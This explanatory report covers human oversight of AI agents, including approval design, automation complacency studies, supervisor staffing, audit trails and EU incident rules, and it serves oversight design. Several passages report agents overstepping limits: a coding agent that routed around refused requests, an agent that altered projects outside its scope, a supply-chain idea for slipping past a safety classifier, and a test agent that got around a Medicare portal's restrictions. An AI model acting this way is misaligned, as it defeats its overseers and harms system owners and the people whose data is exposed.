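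Approving a plan gives people a decision they can engage with, as the 39% rejection rate suggests. The danger is assuming that the agent will follow the plan. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 experienced developers described several kinds of supervision, including planning with their agents. They also described shortcuts, such as taking passed tests as a guarantee of correct code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists another shortcut from the same interviews, which was to treat the plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. The plan isn't always a reliable guide. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. Plan approval works better when software compares each action with the approved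 plan and asks for approval again when they differ.

Automatic screening is becoming the usual choice for coding agents. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by November. Fatigue does not affect the screening, but its errors are consistent, so an attacker can look for them. The safety company Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Willison suggests an attack might still work if a harmless-looking software package contains instructions for the agent to download a second package that steals data.

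Blocking too much also causes problems. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested two classifiers that decide which permissions a task needs. One removed a necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and the other did so in 11% but left more risk. In Claude Code, the agent looks for another approach after a block, and the program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It makes sense to involve a person at that point, because harmful requests should be much more common among those that remain.

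The remedies work best in combination because each misses different problems. Screening can handle routine actions, a person can approve the plan and the few irreversible actions, and fixed limits can contain whatever the others miss. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. As with the shop's 15-minute hold on refunds, the user doesn't have to do anything unless something looks wrong.

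### Making refusal a real option

A person can only refuse sensibly if they know what they would be refusing and what would happen next. Many requests provide neither. In this invented example, an agent wants to pay a refund above its $100 limit:

| | A request that invites a click | A request that a supervisor could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Run the refund tool? | Pay $240 to the customer's card for one coat |
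| Fit with the task | Not shown | The customer asked for an exchange |
| Evidence | "The customer qualifies" | Delivered 12 days ago, and the carrier has no record of a return |
| Undoing it | Not shown | Possible for 15 minutes after approval |
| Choices | Allow or deny | Pay, refuse this payment, refuse any refund on this order, or take over the conversation |
| Reach of a yes | Unclear | This payment only |
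| After a refusal | Unclear | The agent tells the customer that a person will reply, and offers nothing else |
| If nobody answers | Unclear | The money stays in the account and the request passes to the next shift |

The first row describes the action's effect, which was missing in the "setup.py" case, instead of the command. The evidence comes from the order database and the carrier, not from the agent. Showing the customer's original request lets the supervisor notice a payment that the rules permit but nobody asked for. Salerno and colleagues recommend separating the question of whether an action is permitted from whether anyone asked for it, and also showing whether the action can be reversed and how.

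The choices in an approval request matter because "deny" is ambiguous. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had respected the refusals. Users often want the agent to find another way, such as finishing the job without opening a confidential file. But someone who refuses a refund because the claim looks fraudulent does not want the agent to send the claimant a $240 voucher instead. The request therefore needs one answer that rules out the action and another that rules out the goal, and the software around the agent has to enforce both.

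A system can also infer too much from approvals. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect tiredness or a deadline. If a program learns from 50 careless clicks that the supervisor likes large refunds, it adopts a policy the supervisor never deliberately chose. Wider permission should require a separate, deliberate choice.

A system should normally treat an unanswered approval request as refused, except when waiting is dangerous. A pain pump that requires a nurse to confirm an unusual setting needs a safe dose to fall back on until the nurse responds.

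Even a well-designed request fails if refusing is too much trouble for the supervisor. Approving takes one click, while refusing means reading the case, writing to an angry customer and falling behind on the rest of the queue. If the shop also measures supervisors by how quickly they clear requests, it rewards them for approving. The owner can make refusing about as easy as approving by letting the supervisor pass a refused case to a colleague and not counting it against their speed.

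## Matching the workload to what people can supervise

A supervisor can pass a refused case to a colleague only if the colleague has time to read it and knows enough to judge it. Requests for help tend to arrive in bursts, so a team can be overwhelmed one afternoon and have almost nothing to do for the next month. Quiet periods are also a problem, because people who rarely have to act pay less attention and may forget how to do it.

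### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), is the classic account of what quiet periods do to operators. Its examples come mostly from process plants, with a few from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can and leave operators the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

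An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and swings back and forth around it. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may control the plant like a beginner. People also normally take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who responds to a sudden alarm has to act without knowing what the plant has been doing.

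Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 to argue that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. Also, if the owner installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

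Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, and that their successors would never acquire those skills. She based the argument in her five-page paper on other people's studies, not an experiment of her own, but later researchers have tested several of its claims.

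The term "out-of-the-loop problem" refers to the difficulty people have in taking over a process they were not controlling. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, cites laboratory work in which people removed from control reacted more slowly and less accurately.

### Failures that people miss

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described in more detail what appears to be one of these experiments.

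In that experiment, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel levels while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, and participants had ten seconds to correct each one the software missed. For one group, the software's reliability stayed constant, with 14 faults corrected per block for half of the group and nine for the other half. For the second group, it alternated between these two rates every ten minutes.

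The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the group whose software varied in reliability did better in all the others. After 40 minutes, these people were catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed. The group whose software had constant reliability continued to catch few of them, usually put at about a third by later writers. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up.

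When the software's reliability stayed constant, it made no significant difference whether it caught 14 out of 16 faults or only nine. This is odd if people become complacent because a machine is good, since software that catches only nine is not good. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way, and then stop revising it. The subgroups were small, so the study could have missed a modest effect of reliability.

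When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently and the effect disappeared. Competing work therefore seems to cause the trouble, and the online shop's supervisor, who answers customers while watching 50 agents, is vulnerable to it. Giving the supervisor nothing else to do might help, but the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could watch effectively, so they don't show what happens in the fifth hour of a shift. The software also failed at least twice every ten minutes, far more often than an owner would tolerate, and people may be worse at noticing rarer failures.

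*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As machines took over more of the work, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people did worse when the machine failed. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a 2025 paper, calls this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The losses seemed to begin mainly when machines went from analysing information to choosing the action. An owner who fears a failure might therefore have an agent gather the facts of a refund case and leave the decision to a person.

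Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. Their doubt is a good reason for caution in applying the result to a nuclear plant, but it matters less for someone supervising many software agents on a screen, because that job looks rather like the laboratory tasks.

### Whether skills fade

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the live image. Doctors then used the software for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer,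 in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

| | Examinations | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, afterwards | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, afterwards | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, yet their unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points within three months. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, and by these figures the centres also went from 795 examinations to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with the software's help, they found fewer adenomas than they had before without it. Skill loss, haste or a different mix of patients could explain that. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it is weak evidence for how quickly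 skills fade.

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014 and found that their manual control and instrument scanning skills had held up reasonably well. The pilots had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. These results partly contradict Bainbridge, who stressed the loss of fine physical control. They also suggest that practice should include diagnosis as well as handling the controls.

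### Whether adding a person improves decisions

Having a person check a machine may make the results worse, though many rules assume it can only help. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined something close to this assumption by combining 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than the AI's own.

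Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 of them. If the same reviewer also overturns 3% of the 950 good decisions, that spoils 28 or 29, and accuracy falls from 95% to about 94%. Review improves accuracy only if

share of errors caught / share of good decisions overturned > number of good decisions / number of errors

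Here the right-hand side is 19, and the reviewer manages about 13. If a better model makes only ten errors in 1,000, the right-hand side rises to 99. A reviewer who was useful can therefore start to do harm when the model improves, even if the reviewer's own performance stays the same.

As with the pain pump, though, overall accuracy can hide the few errors that do the most harm, and supervision often exists to catch those. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly measured average performance on a set task, so they are weak evidence about rare disasters.

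In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 policies of this kind and found that they depend on abilities people mostly lack, such as telling when to overrule an algorithm. He argued that the policies also do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe and shifting blame to front-line staff. He would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public should then be able to review the agency's case.

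The demand for evidence is Green's most useful idea, because it treats oversight like any other safety measure. Gathering evidence could be slow, and there may be no relevant studies for a new kind of AI agent. But the agency could run a small trial first, which is a minor burden compared with relying for years on reviewers who catch nothing.

A newer experiment shows that oversight can still help. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built websites with 16 kinds of trick, such as pre-ticked boxes. Participants did some tasks themselves, and for others they watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent using the site. They could let the recording run to approve the agent's actions, or skip ahead to object.

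People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when supervising than when working alone, four equally often and two less often. The paper reports an improvement in 14, but that count includes the four ties. Avoidance of the ticked boxes rose from 33% to 80%. Each percentage seems to come from only 10 to 12 people.

Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting the terms without scrolling through them, and this counted as avoiding the trick. They also noticed slightly less when supervising, saying they had seen nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and thirteen had to guess why it had made its choices. A supervisor who stops anything strange can evidently prevent harm without understanding it, as long as stopping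 has little downside.

### How developers oversee software agents

Experiments like these give people a single task and ask them to check it. Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to know what supervision looks like at work, so in July and August 2025 they interviewed the 17 experienced developers whose shortcuts came up earlier. They sorted what the developers did into four forms of oversight:

- setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task
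- planning the task together with the agent
- watching it work
- reviewing the result.

Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning while it ran, and the rest only glanced at it. They preferred to split the work into small pieces beforehand and check each piece afterwards. This seems sensible, given what is known about attention and how poorly intervening halfway worked. One developer said that an agent seldom got back on track after a correction, so the only option was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

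Reviewing agents' work was difficult. One developer struggled to change a font size in a program an agent had written because they knew the code only superficially. Another said that each correction can alter other parts of the code, so all of it needs checking again. Participants checked more when the stakes were higher. One approved every line of serious software, while others let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

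Besides trusting plans and test results, the developers also saved effort by skimming summaries and lists of changes for anything odd, and by deferring to the agent on subjects they did not know. One shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another felt more confident when two agents agreed, which is reasonable only if the agents tend to make different mistakes.

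Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, since nobody can read everything. Their evidence comes from interviews with 17 people, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most participants gave agents small tasks, which are easier to leave unwatched. Longer tasks would make the final review more demanding.

In a 2026 position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervision requires attention, knowledge of the subject and critical judgement, which people maintain by doing the work that an agent now does for them. The agent also produces more material than they can read, so they rely on quick impressions. People who are still learning may never gain the knowledge they need to supervise.

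Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop, though they report no case in which anyone has observed the whole loop. If a developer trains a system on what users approve, and the users are tired, the system may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Those summaries encourage more careless approval, which then goes into the next round of training.

They answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Their reply is that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They reply that tired people do not read explanations closely, and that wrong explanations can mislead them. The third is that better-trained AI will need no supervision. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such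 a system, and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less critical.

These replies show that the worry is reasonable. They don't establish how fast supervisors lose skill, or whether supervising is the cause. Much of the cited evidence, including an early study of brain activity during essay writing, concerns people who use AI to do their own work rather than people whose job is to check the AI's work. A supervisor who regularly finds and explains errors might even become more skilled. Testing an experienced group at intervals over a year would do much to settle the question.

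### Rotation, practice and deliberate pauses

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies and expect them to work best together. Breaks and rotation have the advantage of helping even after the supervisor's judgement has declined.

**Rotation** fits the evidence on attention, since complacency appeared after about 20 minutes in the simulator, but each new supervisor needs time to understand what is going on. If someone new takes over every half hour and spends the last 15 minutes of the previous turn watching alongside the outgoing supervisor, each post needs one and a half people. Longer turns require fewer people but leave more time for attention to drift. Moving people between supervising agents and doing the same work by hand may be a better compromise, because it also gives them practice.

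The 1992 report offers some support for this. In its other experiment, people alternated between ten minutes with one task automated and ten minutes of doing every task manually, and they did no worse when they returned to manual work. This unsurprising result shows only that ten minutes of automation does no lasting harm.

Practice has a mixed record because it can mean different things. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator training where that is impossible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so she wanted them to teach general strategies. She knew of one plant where the operators would switch to manual control at night unless managers were present.

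In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy reported that after they gave people the gauges back for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment, the same people detected more failures. But *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that training or instructions cannot prevent people from following a machine's bad advice. Both findings can be right, because doing the task by hand renews a person's involvement in it, while more hours supervising a reliable machine mostly confirm that it is reliable. The shop could have its supervisor answer customers without an agent for the first hour of each shift, which would also show whether the supervisor still knows the return policy.

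**Deliberate pauses** make people think before they see or accept the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in 2021 that people were less likely to accept wrong advice with such designs, such as being asked to decide for themselves first, than with a plain explanation. People also liked these designs less. Pauses make sense for a few important decisions, but if every decision had one, supervisors would just click through them, and pauses take time that supervisors may not have.

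Testing supervisors with planted errors is more contentious. Mitchell and colleagues propose inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and treating a missed one as a sign that the supervisor needs a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible if supervisors know that tests occur and learn straight afterwards which errors were planted. Managers must also avoid using the results to rank staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure instead of supervising well.

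### How many machines one person can handle

Every remedy takes some of the supervisor's time, so the owner needs to know how much time the supervisor has. In the early 2000s, roboticists including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich developed a measure called fan-out, which is the number of machines one person can handle at once. It depends on interaction time, which is how long the person spends on a machine each time it needs help, and neglect time, which is how long the machine can then work acceptably by itself.

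While one machine works by itself, the person can help others, and the number of others is the neglect time divided by the interaction time. Adding the first machine gives the total:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In another example with invented figures, a fleet has 40 driverless vehicles. On an ordinary day, each vehicle requests one minute of help from a person every 20 minutes and works alone for the other 19. During a power cut, each requests two minutes of help every four minutes.

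| | Ordinary day | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Neglect time | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Fan-out | 19 / 1 + 1 = 20 | 2 / 2 + 1 = 2 |
| Calls from the whole fleet | 2 a minute | 10 a minute |
| People needed full time for 40 vehicles | 2 | 20 |

The calls come five times as often and last twice as long, so the work grows tenfold although the fleet is the same size.

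Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that the person switches instantly between machines and never loses track. If it takes 30 seconds to work out what each vehicle is facing, the interaction time rises to a minute and a half and the fan-out on an ordinary day drops from 20 to below 14. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included the time that simulated drones spent waiting for their operator, the predicted number of drones per person fell by up to 67%, mainly because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. Even in a highly automated design, where operators only had to deal with exceptions, the number fell by 36%.

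### Why averages mislead

The table suggests that two people are enough on an ordinary day, but this would work only if the calls came at perfectly regular intervals. Real calls sometimes arrive together, and a team with no spare time never catches up. The formula that call centres use for random arrivals gives these results for two calls a minute, lasting one minute on average:

| People on duty | Share of time busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait, over all calls |
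|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 3 | 67% | 44% | 27 seconds |
| 4 | 50% | 17% | 5 seconds |

The formula slightly overestimates delays for a small fleet because it assumes that vehicles already waiting can make new calls. The fourth person still makes a clear difference. A manager who looks only at averages will see that the team is idle half the time and may be tempted to cut it, but that idle time keeps the wait short.

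If the power fails while four people are on duty, they can together finish two calls a minute, but the fleet would make ten if no vehicle had to wait. The queue soon levels off because waiting vehicles make no new calls. With 40 vehicles and two answers a minute, each vehicle gets an answer every 20 minutes. It spends two of those minutes driving, two getting help and 16 waiting. At any moment about 32 of the 40 vehicles are waiting, even though the team is twice the size that the ordinary average workload requires.

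Monthly figures would hardly reveal the danger, because five hours without power in a 30-day month raise the average number of people needed from 2 to only about 2.1. A power cut, a flood or a bad software update affects every machine at once, but the average is calculated as if calls were independent. Under the earlier time test, the queue adds 16 minutes to pick-up, however quickly each person works.

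### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Residents filmed Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on while other traffic tried to get round them. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

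Waymo explained on 23 December that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that this is safe. The company said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

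Independent reporting supports the parts of this account that outsiders could see. Reuters and local outlets described the stalled cars and the suspension, and a state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, said it was looking into the incident. The reporters had no access to the queue, so the explanation for the delays comes from Waymo alone. It is plausible, partly because it doesn't flatter the company. Accounts of how the cars came off the road differ somewhat in emphasis. Waymo wrote that it had paused the service as officials were urging people to stay at home, while Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company and asked it to remove the cars immediately.

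Waymo's explanation included the number of crossings, but not the number of requests, how long cars waited or how many staff were available. If one crossing in ten had led to a one-minute request, staff would have had 700 minutes of work. That would occupy fewer than two people if spread over seven hours, or about 12 if it all came within one hour. The 70 or so remote staff that Waymo later reported having on duty could have handled either load. The real requests must therefore have been more frequent, longer or closer together, or far fewer people must have been free to answer them. Without the other numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo had too few staff or whether no realistic number would have been enough.

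The software usually keeps driving while it waits for advice, but during the power cut some cars could not continue without an answer. At the dark junctions, a request for advice worked more like a request for approval, and every delay in answering left a car in the road.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. In fan-out terms, this lengthens the neglect time, which is much cheaper than keeping a large reserve of staff who are needed for only a few hours a year. It also removes a human check from junctions where other drivers are behaving unpredictably. Whether this makes those junctions more dangerous depends on how often the check caught real mistakes, which Waymo did not publish either.

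The company could also limit how many requests its cars make. Parked cars make none, so when the average wait passes a set limit, the fleet can stop accepting new trips and send free cars to the kerb before the queue grows. Someone has to choose that limit in advance and authorise the staff on duty to apply it, because by the time a mayor calls, the cars are already blocking junctions.

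## Keeping records and testing whether supervision works

Outsiders couldn't judge Waymo's staffing during the San Francisco power cut because the company published so few figures. Investigators inside an organisation have the same difficulty when nobody has kept the records they need. Records also cover only failures that have already happened, so the owner has to test supervisors to find out how they would handle others.

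### What an audit trail must hold

An audit trail is good enough if someone who was not there can use it to work out what happened and why. That requires seven kinds of information. In this invented case, the online shop's agent refunds a customer $240 for a coat they never returned, after the supervisor approved the payment.

| What to record | Entry in this case | What stays unknown without it |
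|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The customer's messages and the order data that the agent retrieved | Whether the agent had wrong facts or misread the right ones |
| System version | The AI model, its instructions and that day's return policy | Whether a recent change caused the mistake |
| Permissions | Refunds up to $100 alone, larger ones with approval | Whether the agent exceeded its authority |
| Actions | Approval request at 14:02, payment request at 14:05 | Which step went wrong |
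| Measured effects | The payment provider's record at 14:06 | Whether any money left the account |
| What the operator was shown | "The customer qualifies", with nothing from the carrier | Whether the supervisor could have known |
| What the operator did | Opened the request at 14:04:50 and approved it three seconds later | Whether the supervisor read it |

The full trail shows that the supervisor approved the refund carelessly and that the request left out the decisive fact. If the trail recorded only the actions and the approval, the supervisor would get all the blame for letting an improper refund through.

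Panels usually assemble each screen from live data and keep no copy, so what the operator saw is easily lost. The shop can store the data behind each screen and the panel's version, and check now and then that it can rebuild the screen from these records. In the Austin school bus case, anyone judging the remote agent's wrong answer would need to see the picture the agent saw, at the same quality.

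The system version covers more than the AI model. Zhu and Cai treat the model, the software around it, the environment and whoever delegates authority as one system, and a change in any of them can change the result. Investigators also can't count on reproducing the agent's behaviour by running it again, because many models generate text partly at random and a supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The trail therefore has to contain the agent's actual output. It should also include the agent's stated reasons, labelled as statements, since they may not be the real cause of what it did.

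### What flight recorders do better

Shneiderman's model for logging was the flight recorder. Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, in cases built to survive a crash. Both run without the crew choosing what to keep. After an accident, an independent body examines the recordings. Most software logs lack that independence because the company that may be at fault holds the only copy.

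Flight recorders also have gaps. On the Ethiopian flight, investigators could only infer from the data that somebody had turned the stabiliser's motor back on. The NTSB has long wanted cockpit cameras to fill such gaps, but pilots' unions have opposed them as an invasion of privacy.

Recorders also overwrite old data. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the whole event. Software logs can be lost in the same way when a program deletes them on a schedule. Somebody on every shift needs the authority to suspend deletion, and should do so after an incident without waiting to learn whether it was serious.

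An AI agent's records are also harder to interpret than a flight recorder's. A flight recorder stores a fixed set of measurements from an aircraft whose design rarely changes, while an agent's customers can type anything and its software may change every week.

### Protecting the records and the people in them

An agent should not be able to edit the record of its own actions, so the software around it should write that record to storage the agent can't change. People may also want to alter a record, particularly a supervisor who made a mistake or a manager who expects a lawsuit.

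A common protection is a hash chain. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry and includes it in the next one. If somebody later changes entry 500, its contents no longer match the code in entry 501. A person with full access could recompute every code from that point on, so the owner should send the latest code to an outside party every hour. The recomputed codes would then differ from the outside party's copy.

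A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find unrecorded events, the shop has to compare its records with someone else's, such as the payment provider's.

The trail also holds customers' addresses and complaints, and sometimes their medical details. Keeping it longer helps investigators find faults that develop slowly, but it also makes a leak worse. The shop can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes, keeping the list of codes elsewhere, and deleting the full text of conversations sooner than the record of payments.

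Deleting one customer's messages breaks a hash chain at that point. One solution is to encrypt each customer's text with a separate key and compute the hashes from the encrypted version. When the shop has to delete the text, it destroys the key, which makes the messages unreadable but leaves the chain intact.

Supervisors also need protection, since the audit trail records every click they make. International aviation rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, partly so that crews will accept being recorded. A shop could similarly promise not to rank its staff by response time.

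### EU duties on logs and serious incidents

The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Its terms "provider" and "deployer" again mean roughly the developer and the owner.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system to record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
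| Keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, each for the logs it controls | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents to the national authority (Article 73) | Provider, whom the deployer must inform immediately | In practice, probably the same dates |
| Report serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55) | The model's provider | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

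The third date is uncertain because Article 73 is in a different chapter from the duties that the EU postponed in July. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems start on the later dates.

A provider will normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Before it informs the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause.

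These duties leave out much of what an investigator would want. Article 12 sets out detailed contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and it does not expressly require a record of what the operator saw. Six months may also be too short, since a rejected job applicant might learn only a year later that the software had a fault. Near misses do not count as "serious incidents", which must have led to death, disrupted infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

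Developers of general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary EU code that gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to people or property. OpenAI signed it, but when its agents filled a German wiki with their own content, The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* pointed out that the event did not fit clearly into either category.

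### The Medicare statistics portal

In an Australian case from 2026, good records existed but nobody read them. OpenAI was running an internal test in which an AI agent without the safeguards of its public models had to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then got around the restrictions on a portal where Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare insurance scheme, publishes statistics. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had accessed information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

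Emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament on 23 November allow an unusually exact timeline. Most of these dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gains access |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access after reviewing old agent runs |
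| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, rate the incident "low" in impact and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | The government announces it |

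Discovery took up to 54 days, and the notice took at least another 29. The news then took nine days to move from the mailbox to the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI attributed its part of the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI's stored records made the discovery possible. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, accepted at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the email. He also said OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was by then searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using about 7,000 processors at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day.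 Checking actions as they happened might have cost less and could have stopped some of them.

Once Services Australia knew where to look, it searched its own logs to see whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI's email described. This was sensible because the finding of "no evidence" of access to patient records depended on how well OpenAI had searched.

The Australian government has still not explained why its systems failed to detect the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had promised that the investigation would examine this, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 10 November he accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but the government did not publish the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

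One recommendation is that the Australian government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendation creates no duty to report and sets no start date. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that Albanese also announced a new AI regulator and standards that would require rapid notification. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

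HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the breach as breaking no current law, while ABC News calls its legality unclear. The police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Getting the news to someone who can act

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia advertised for security warnings, as an outside researcher who found the same weakness probably would have. But OpenAI knew that its own agent had caused the breach, and it could have telephoned. A notice should go to a named person who has to acknowledge it. If that person doesn't, the sender should try someone else.

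The "low" rating also caused delay. It was fair as a measure of the damage, but it didn't reflect the fact that an AI agent had broken into a government system and neither side had noticed at the time. An incident should have one rating for the harm it did and another for what it shows about the safeguards. A high score on either should be enough to escalate it to senior people.

For the online shop, the routes might look like this (the times are suggestions):

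| Who hears | Of which events | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Anything that they can still stop or limit | Seconds to minutes |
| Owner | Harm already done, a failed safeguard, or an alarm that nobody answered | Within an hour if it is continuing, otherwise the next working day |
| Developer | A fault that could affect other customers | The same day, with the relevant part of the audit trail |
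| Regulator | Whatever the law defines as reportable | Within the legal deadline, with an incomplete report first if necessary |
| Those harmed | Anything that affected their money, data or safety | As soon as they could do something to protect themselves |

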